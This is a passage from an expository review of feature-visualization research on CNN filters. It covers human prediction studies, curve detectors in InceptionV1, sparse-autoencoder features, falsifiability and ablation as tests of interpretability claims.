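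In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the responses of filters in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one filter, usually nine that activated it very strongly and nine very weakly. These were either photographs or optimised images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. The participant also saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the filter more, so guessing would be right half the time.

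The two new photographs came from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One was among the 110 that activated the filter most, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least. Participants had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each trial.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. The second had 23, of whom 13 were laypeople. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

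| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 45 filters | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, 80 filters | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, 80 filters | One strongest | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to chance, so optimised images do help. Photographs help more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a baseline. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

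The last row is the most relevant to anyone who looks at one optimised image per filter. If a viewer either knows the answer or guesses at random, 65% accuracy means the viewer knew the answer in only 30% of trials. With nine optimised images of each kind, that share rises to 44% in the second experiment and 64% in the first. Several participants said the weakest images were important to their decisions. They could sometimes rule out one photograph because it resembled those images, without working out what the filter responds to.

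Inexperience and the choice of filters probably explain little of the weaker results with optimised images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and filters that researchers had picked because their pictures were easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

Another possible explanation is that the optimised images were too extreme, since they activated the filters about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search as soon as an image activated the filter as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast, showed hardly anything meaningful, and looked no more like photographs than the original optimised images.

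Some filters were much harder than others. For one, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. For another, the reverse was true. Borowski and colleagues thought these filters were difficult because their reference images varied, as one would expect if a filter responds to several features. Ten answers per filter are too few to be sure, but these two cases are another reason to look at both kinds of image.

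One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test itself used photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because people want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That justifies the choice of test, but the objection still affects how to interpret the 92%. The reference photographs and the correct answer came from the same small group of strongly activating images. If they all show dogs on grass, a participant can match them without knowing whether the filter responds to the dog or the grass.

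### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Olah and colleagues argued in 2017 that optimised images have an advantage here, because optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a filter and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the response most, and the other where it left the response highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the filter more. Someone who knows that a filter responds to dogs' heads should choose the copy with the head visible.

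The filters came from nine layers of InceptionV1. Each participant saw one of five types of reference image, with 50 people recruited online for each type:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs, or five photographs and four optimised images, or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The only statistically significant difference was between having reference images and having none. By the survey's measure, the optimised images had a utility of about 0.07, compared with roughly 0.3 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

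Participants without reference images were right more than half the time because the photograph contains clues. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object is more visible would be right in 63% of trials, as would someone who always chose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Participants who saw reference images did about four percentage points better than either rule.

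The difficulty of some questions probably explains the low scores better than carelessness does. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, answered all the questions themselves and were only 1 to 6% better than the other participants. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the response, and these differences varied widely. A square of fixed size also can't cover exactly the part that matters. The task may therefore underestimate what viewers know, but it should do so for all the types of reference image, so the results still don't support the claim that optimised images are better at revealing causes.

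People also disagreed about what the pictures implied. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and no comparison scored above 0.40. Participants who saw optimised images were relatively inconsistent with each other, so two researchers might well describe the same optimised image differently.

### Larger and newer networks

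These experiments used a single network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they need less superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images from the web.

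The researchers picked units at random from many layers of each network, 767 in total, and had 30 people judge each one. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were harder. Accuracy was lower with optimised images than with photographs for every network, and it tended to be lower for networks that were better at classifying images.

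Part of that decline may come from the method rather than the networks, because researchers had developed the recipe for optimised images mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to compensate by adjusting the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, but they could not revisit every other setting. They also knew of no generally accepted recipe for transformers.

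Optimised images were significantly more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. This fits the theory, since small changes to an image affect such a network less, which is similar to a limit on steepness. But photographs were far more helpful even for this network.

All these scores come from choices between extreme photographs. The images a filter receives usually fall in between, as at $x=0.5$ in the three-function example. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice harder with less extreme photographs, they found that interpretability "breaks down dramatically". An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't mean that viewers can predict most of a unit's responses.

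They released all the answers so that others could develop measures that don't need human participants. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel presented work on such a measure at a workshop in 2024. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also proposes automatic scores, including one for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and one for whether they show several distinct things. User studies tested how well these scores match human perception. But images can share a clear theme without helping anyone predict the unit's responses. Similarly, the study in which 58 people preferred VITAL's images measured preference, not prediction.

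### Why people can do better than chance

By Theorem 2, no decoder can reliably tell which extreme a response is closer to, yet people using optimised images answered correctly in up to 82% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues explain that these findings are compatible because a viewer's way of reading pictures may happen to suit a particular unit. For every unit where it works, another possible function has the same pictures but would make the viewer's answer wrong, and the viewer has no known way of telling in advance which function is in the network. The task was also easier than the theorem's, because participants chose between two extreme photographs instead of judging an arbitrary image.

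In the three-function example, a viewer who always assumes a straight line will do well if most filters in trained networks are nearly straight. The theorem allows for the other two functions but doesn't establish how common they are. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on ImageNet tends to produce filters that suit human viewers. The experiments partly answer this question, since people did much better than chance even though most of the filters were chosen at random. Filters that completely mislead viewers about extreme photographs therefore seem to be the exception in these networks, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary photographs.

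The theorems apply equally to photographs and optimised images, so they don't explain why participants did better with photographs in the two-photograph task. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network processes optimised images differently from photographs, and they suggest that this may be the cause. This is plausible, but they measured the difference only for output units, while the participants judged filters inside the network. It may also matter that people have much more practice at comparing photographs than at interpreting optimised images.

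### Straighter searches and easier filters

If simple functions are easier to predict, people should do better with units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using the answers that participants in the 2023 study had given with optimised images. For each unit, they started a search from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most and ran it for 512 steps. At each step $j$, they measured the angle between the current gradient $g_j$ and the next one:

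$$a_j = \angle(g_j,\ g_{j+1}).$$

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle would always be zero. The more the gradient turns, the less linear the unit is along the path.

At the start of the search, the angle had a rank correlation of −0.36 with how often people chose correctly (p = 0.001), so units whose gradient turned less tended to be easier to interpret. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and it weakened as the researchers included more of the search. A second measure, which compares the whole path with a straight line from the starting photograph to the optimised image, had a correlation of only 0.02.

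Geirhos and colleagues call the result preliminary. They calculated the correlation for many different path lengths, and the strongest of many correlations usually looks more convincing than it should. The units also came from different layers, which may affect both their linearity and how easily people recognise what they respond to. If the result holds up, it would make some sense that the first few steps matter, because the search is then still close to a photograph, and participants had to judge photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks to be more linear and then checking whether people find their units easier to interpret. That would be a much stronger test than a correlation within one network.

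## From a picture to a claim about a learned feature

Researchers usually want more from an optimised image than a prediction. When the image looks like a dog's head, they conclude that the filter has learned to detect dogs' heads. That conclusion depends on several premises, and the search that produced the image supports only the first.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

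1. The optimised image strongly activates the filter.
2. The filter responds to what a viewer sees in the image.
3. It responds to the same thing in natural images.
4. It responds to nothing else.
5. The network uses the response.

Each premise can be false for its own reasons, and each needs its own test:

| Premise | What can make it false | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong activation | The search stalled, or the pre-activation stayed below zero | Run the finished image through the unaltered network and compare the response with those to photographs |
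| 2. Visible cause | A constraint, a generator or the starting image supplied the content, or the filter responds to a fine texture that viewers overlook | Draw images that differ in one property at a time |
| 3. Natural images | The filter is dead on photographs, or photographs activate it for another reason | Run a stated dataset through the network |
| 4. Nothing else | The filter is polysemantic or multifaceted | Look at photographs from the whole range of responses |
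| 5. Use | Later layers ignore the filter or can do without it | Examine the outgoing weights, then remove the filter and measure the effect |

Filter A, the dead filter in the two-pixel example, satisfies the first two premises but fails the third. The cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 fails the fourth. A filter whose outgoing weights are all zero can satisfy the first four but fail the fifth. Even if each of the last four premises held for 90% of filters, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66%.

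The claim "this filter responds to curves" needs only the first three. "This filter is a curve detector" also needs the fourth, and the claim that the network uses this filter to help recognise wheels needs all five.

### How the curve-detector study tested them

The best defence of optimised images is that careful researchers don't rely on them alone. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues give seven arguments that a family of filters in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, detects curves. The first is the optimised image. The other six are dataset examples, drawn curves, rotated photographs, the weights that lead into the filters, the weights that lead out of them, and a version of the filters that the researchers built by hand. *Curve Detectors* reports the tests of the filters' responses in detail. The family has ten filters, and much of the work concerns one of them, 3b:379.

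Every optimised image for these filters showed a curve, even when the researchers added the diversity term. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link, since the search added everything in the image to raise the response. This claim is too strong, because constraints and starting images can also add content. The pictures also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. *Curve Detectors* offers several hypotheses about combing without favouring any, so part of the picture remains unexplained even for these very well-studied filters.

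The researchers then ran ImageNet through the network. The pre-activation of 3b:379 averaged about −200 and was positive in 11% of cases. Random samples of photographs from different parts of the range showed a fairly orderly progression:

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
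| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate filter 3b:379 show clocks. To test whether the filter detects clocks, the researchers multiplied each output of the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, which gives the exact contribution of each earlier filter. They then made optimised images of these contributions for individual photographs, and the images showed curves.

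Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the filter's responses. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. They matched the responses well at the high end, but strong responses are so rare that most of the photographs with curves seemed to fall among the weak and zero responses. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each response by its size. If $p(a)$ is the probability of response $a$, and $P(c \mid a)$ is the share of photographs with that response that have label $c$, the contribution of the label is

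$$\frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,P(c \mid a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}.$$

Suppose a filter outputs 0 for 89% of photographs, 10 for another 10% and 200 for the last 1%. Its average output is 3, and the 1% of photographs with the highest output account for two thirds of it. For filter 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the average output.

That leaves 45% for photographs that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. *Curve Detectors* attributes this remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the filter. Cammarata had found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, and pictures of the contributions revealed curves he had missed. The explanation may well be right, but the labels were valuable because they came from outside the network, and the researchers overruled them using a visualisation made with the network.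 A second person could have relabelled the disputed photographs instead.

Curves in photographs do not come with a known radius or orientation, so the researchers drew their own. Some of the drawings activated the filters up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and the best ones had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimised image. Colour made little difference. The researchers also drew angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the filters. An angle produced some response when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and the response rose as they rounded off the corner. These results support the second premise much better than the picture does, because an angle could easily have worked as well as a curve.

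Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so "responds to curves" is an approximation even here.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, which comes from outside this group, also describes an experiment with drawn shapes, using 362 that neuroscientists had previously used to study the brain. It found single units in the network that were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary.

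In another test, the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve filter. That filter's response faded, and the filter for the next orientation in the family began to respond. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of another network by hand to do the same. The hand-set filters responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did, over a range of sizes and orientations. If the researchers had misunderstood the mechanism, this match would have been unlikely. It does not rule out a rare second function in the original filters, and the researchers acknowledge in *Zoom In* that these filters have many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

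For these ten filters, the evidence for the first three premises is good, and any second function would have to be rare or weak. Later filters for circles and spirals use the curve detectors in the expected way, which supports the fifth premise.

The work took months, though the researchers had expected to need a week. *Curve Detectors* says they had understood the basics "at our first glance", and argues that an optimised image together with dataset examples is usually strong evidence of a filter's main function. The first glance was right for curve detectors, but the researchers had chosen this family partly because it is easy to test, so its success is a poor guide to how often first glances are right in later layers. Filter 4a:406, in the next layer, seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show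 the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it more plausibly detects tilted circles.

### Curve features that no single filter shows

The curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover the full circle evenly. *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps at the top of the range of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom, and suggests that "double curve" filters, which respond to two different orientations, help to fill them. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts individual units into groups, so it could not list a feature that several filters share.

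Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers, each with two to eight times as many units as its layer or branch had filters. When Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves, some of the autoencoders' features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations where no filter did. The network therefore represented curves that pictures of every filter would not have revealed.

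Other filters turned out to be mixtures:

| Filter | Earlier description | Features that the autoencoder found |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b, 359 | Double curve | Two single curves at different orientations, and one double curve |
| mixed3b, 376 | Boundary, with a preference for fur on one side | A general boundary and a fur boundary |
| conv2d1, 44 | Uncategorised | Brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns |

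Gorton did not expect to find a double curve among the features of filter 359 and suspected a fault in the autoencoder. Two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties supported this suspicion. As the penalty rose, the strongest response of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. The check is sensible, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

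Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without systematically testing how typical they are. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained on only one branch of mixed3b. In a later experiment on the whole layer, many features spanned several branches, so the original list was probably incomplete.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, offer a different description of the same curves. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which directions come in blocks that switch on together, so one feature can occupy a region with several dimensions. A single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through an angle $\theta$, the block's output traces a closed loop, which one can write as a sum of waves:

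$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega}\big(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big).$$

The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The second repeats every 180°, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve filters respond to two opposite orientations.

On this account, both the ten filters and Gorton's additional features are slices of one continuous feature. However, the block had 16 dimensions, enough room for several separate curve features, so finding them all in one block does not prove that they form a single feature. The three studies agree that this layer represents the orientation of curves, but they differ widely on how many features are involved.

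### What the strongest photographs leave out

Dataset examples are the usual check on an optimised image, but researchers often look only at the few that activate the filter most strongly. If a filter responds to 11% of 50,000 photographs, the top nine are 0.16% of those 5,500. The filter could be responding to something quite different in the rest, and neither the optimised image nor the top nine would show it.

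To avoid this, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest response into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. The method shows the variety of a filter's responses but gives little indication of how common each kind is. *Curve Detectors* found that the positive responses of 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution. If the highest response is ten times the average positive one, the lowest interval contains about 63% of positive responses and the highest contains fewer than one in 10,000. A viewer still sees the same number of photographs from both. Fong and Vedaldi, whom *Probing the Probes* cites on this point, also recommend looking at several quantiles, which divide the photographs by rank rather than by strength of response.

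Negative pre-activations are harder to interpret because the ReLU turns them all into zero. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) compared the photographs that most excite a unit of InceptionV1 with those that most inhibit it. In the first layer, the two sets are roughly colour-reversed versions of each other, and people could learn to predict one from the other. In later layers, the pairings looked arbitrary and people could not learn to predict them, so a picture of what excites a deep filter is little help in guessing what suppresses it.

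A zero can also have very different causes. Hamblin and colleagues split a filter's pre-activation $f$ into positive and negative contributions from the outputs $h_i$ of an earlier layer:

$$S_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}, \qquad E^+ = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0).$$

The pre-activation is then roughly $E^+ - E^-$. For the curve detector 3b:379, a patch of plain colour makes both terms almost zero. Other photographs make both terms large, but they mostly cancel, for example when the preferred curve appears in one place and an opposing curve in another. Hamblin and colleagues call these photographs maximally tense. They give the example of a banana filter that needs negative weights to keep it from responding to a duck's yellow bill. Without those weights, the filter would be worse at distinguishing bananas from other things, but its optimised image could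 look much the same.

Tense photographs can mislead too. If a layer stores features in superposition, unrelated features can slightly excite a filter through interference, and some negative weights may exist only to cancel that excitation. A photograph would then look tense even though it contains nothing relevant to the filter's feature.

### Claims that no result could refute

In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that many studies of neural networks never state what result would prove them wrong. They think visualisation makes this worse, because a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They warn that pictures encourage three assumptions: that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of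 the task, and that the unit is representative of the network. The first covers premises 2 to 4, and the second resembles premise 5. The third goes beyond a claim about one filter.

Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a unit that responds to random noise. Suppose the unit's response measures how probable an image is when every pixel value varies independently around grey, following a normal distribution. The most probable image is plain grey, so the search returns it. But in an image made of 150,528 pixel values, nearly all noise looks like static and lies about 388 times the standard deviation of a single value from plain grey ($\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$). The search has correctly found the image with the highest response, but that image looks nothing like the noise the unit detects.

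Leavitt and Morcos then take a vague hypothesis and improve it step by step:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Weakness or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective units are the foundation of the network's function | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such units should exist | Testable, but they could exist without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing such units should lower it | Predicts the effect of an intervention |
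| Strong | Removing curve-selective units should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Also predicts what should happen if the network relies on directions that combine several units |

An optimised image by itself supports roughly the weak hypothesis, since it helps to show that a unit with a certain preference exists. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using pictures as a source of hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses in other ways.

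Work by Olah and colleagues from 2017 to 2020 has been classed among studies whose claims rest only on visualisation or other qualitative evidence. That description fits many of the captions in *Feature Visualization*, but it fits *Curve Detectors* less well, because several of that paper's tests could have contradicted its claims. Some of its conclusions are harder to refute, though. The paper says that the filters together span all orientations, yet it reports gaps, and it attributes many disagreements with the hand labels to errors in the labels. None of its seven arguments includes a measurement of how much accuracy the network loses on round objects without its curve detectors, which the strong hypothesis would require.

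*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to more recent work. It finds that studies which intervene in a network more often state weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. It says that a properly falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault needs a stable unit, predictable effects of changing that unit and clear criteria for success.

### What ablation adds

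Ablation means disabling part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring what changes. It tests the fifth premise most directly, because the other tests show what activates a filter rather than what the filter does for the network.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an experiment on a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. One filter responded to snow, and removing it lowered the accuracy for the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. Snow matters in that class, so the drop supports both the filter's label and the claim that the network uses the filter. In a network that generates pictures of churches, disabling 20 tree filters removed more than half of the tree pixels.

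Results for classification as a whole are less consistent. Feucht and Bau report that filters that were easier to interpret also mattered more for recognising scenes. Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments by Morcos and colleagues on class-selective units, whose responses differ strongly between classes. Networks that generalised better did not have more class-selective units, and in some cases their units were less selective. Amjad and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others when units were removed one at a time, but seemed mildly beneficial when many were removed together. These results do not directly contradict each other, because a unit can be easy to interpret without being class-selective. For example, a curve detector responds to wheels, plates and clocks, which belong to different classes.

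Redundancy is one reason removing single units can be misleading. Suppose two filters both output 1 for snow, and the network recognises a ski resort whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. The network still recognises the resort after losing either filter, but fails after losing both, so both will appear useless to a researcher who tests them one at a time.

The opposite error is also possible. The filter mentioned earlier that outputs 1 for every image carries no information, but later layers have adapted to that constant, so setting it to zero shifts their pre-activations and may reduce accuracy. Replacing a filter's output with its average over the dataset avoids this problem. This filter's average is 1, so the replacement would correctly show no effect.

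Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that trained with it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. In a separate study, they therefore penalised class selectivity during training. The networks still learned to classify with little of it, and some became more accurate. A similar experiment for a curve detector would be to train a network that cannot form one and test whether it still recognises round objects.

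Ablation also provides little evidence about the second, third and fourth premises. Removing a filter that responds to both snow and white tablecloths could cause the same drop for ski resorts, so a researcher who measures only that class would not discover the filter's response to tablecloths.

### Four claims that researchers make

The number of pictures made by visualising every filter in a layer depends only on the number of filters, so 512 pictures don't show that the layer has learned 512 features. If the search maximises the pre-activation, it can return 512 pictures for an untrained layer too. After training, some pictures may belong to dead filters and others may blend several features, while features in superposition may have no picture of their own, like Gorton's missing curves. A single block can also produce many pictures. The 2026 study by Fel and colleagues includes a series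 of optimised images for different positions within one block in DINOv3. The images change smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower, and counting each as a separate feature would make the block look like many.

Matching pictures are similarly weak evidence that two networks share a feature. Filters P and Q in the previous section have the same optimised image, but their responses to natural images have a correlation of −1. A better test is to run the same photographs through both networks and compare the responses, then repeat the comparison with drawn images, because photographs alone might not distinguish a curve detector in one network from a clock detector in the other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claim that similar features form in different networks, and they report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, but they call the general claim speculative.

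The label "dog detector" depends on all of the first four premises, and the fourth is usually the weakest. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 whose optimised image shows a dog's head with impossible geometry. Photographs support the label, and the researchers suggest testing it further by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles. Automatic labels are based on less evidence. In the scene-classification experiment that Feucht and Bau describe, a program took the image regions where a filter's response was in its top 1% and measured their overlap with regions that a second network had labelled as, for example, a plane or fur. If a filter is active at 11% of positions, such a test leaves out about 90% of its positive responses.

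*Probing the Probes* tested simple classifiers trained to recognise 148 concepts from the outputs of a late layer in ResNet-50. For each concept, the researchers then trained a second classifier only on images without the concept, using the first one's false alarms as the positive examples. The second set still recognised the concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. Something that merely accompanies horses, such as a fence or a field, can thus be nearly as good a signal as the horse. These classifiers combine many filters, so the figures do not apply directly to single ones, but a filter that responds to collars and leads could be mislabelled a "dog detector" in the same way. Testing the filter on dogs in unusual settings and on collars without dogs would reveal the mistake.

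A blank picture does not show that a filter is useless. The blank may come from the starting image or the objective, as it did for most of the filters that Jacquemod visualised from noise, so the first step is to run the dataset through the network. If the filter outputs zero at every position for every image, removing it cannot change the network's output on those images, so no ablation is needed. If it responds to even a few images, finding out whether it is useful requires examining its outgoing weights and running an ablation. The ablation should include the photographs that activate the filter, because a filter for a rare object may matter a lot for one class but hardly affect the average accuracy over a thousand classes.
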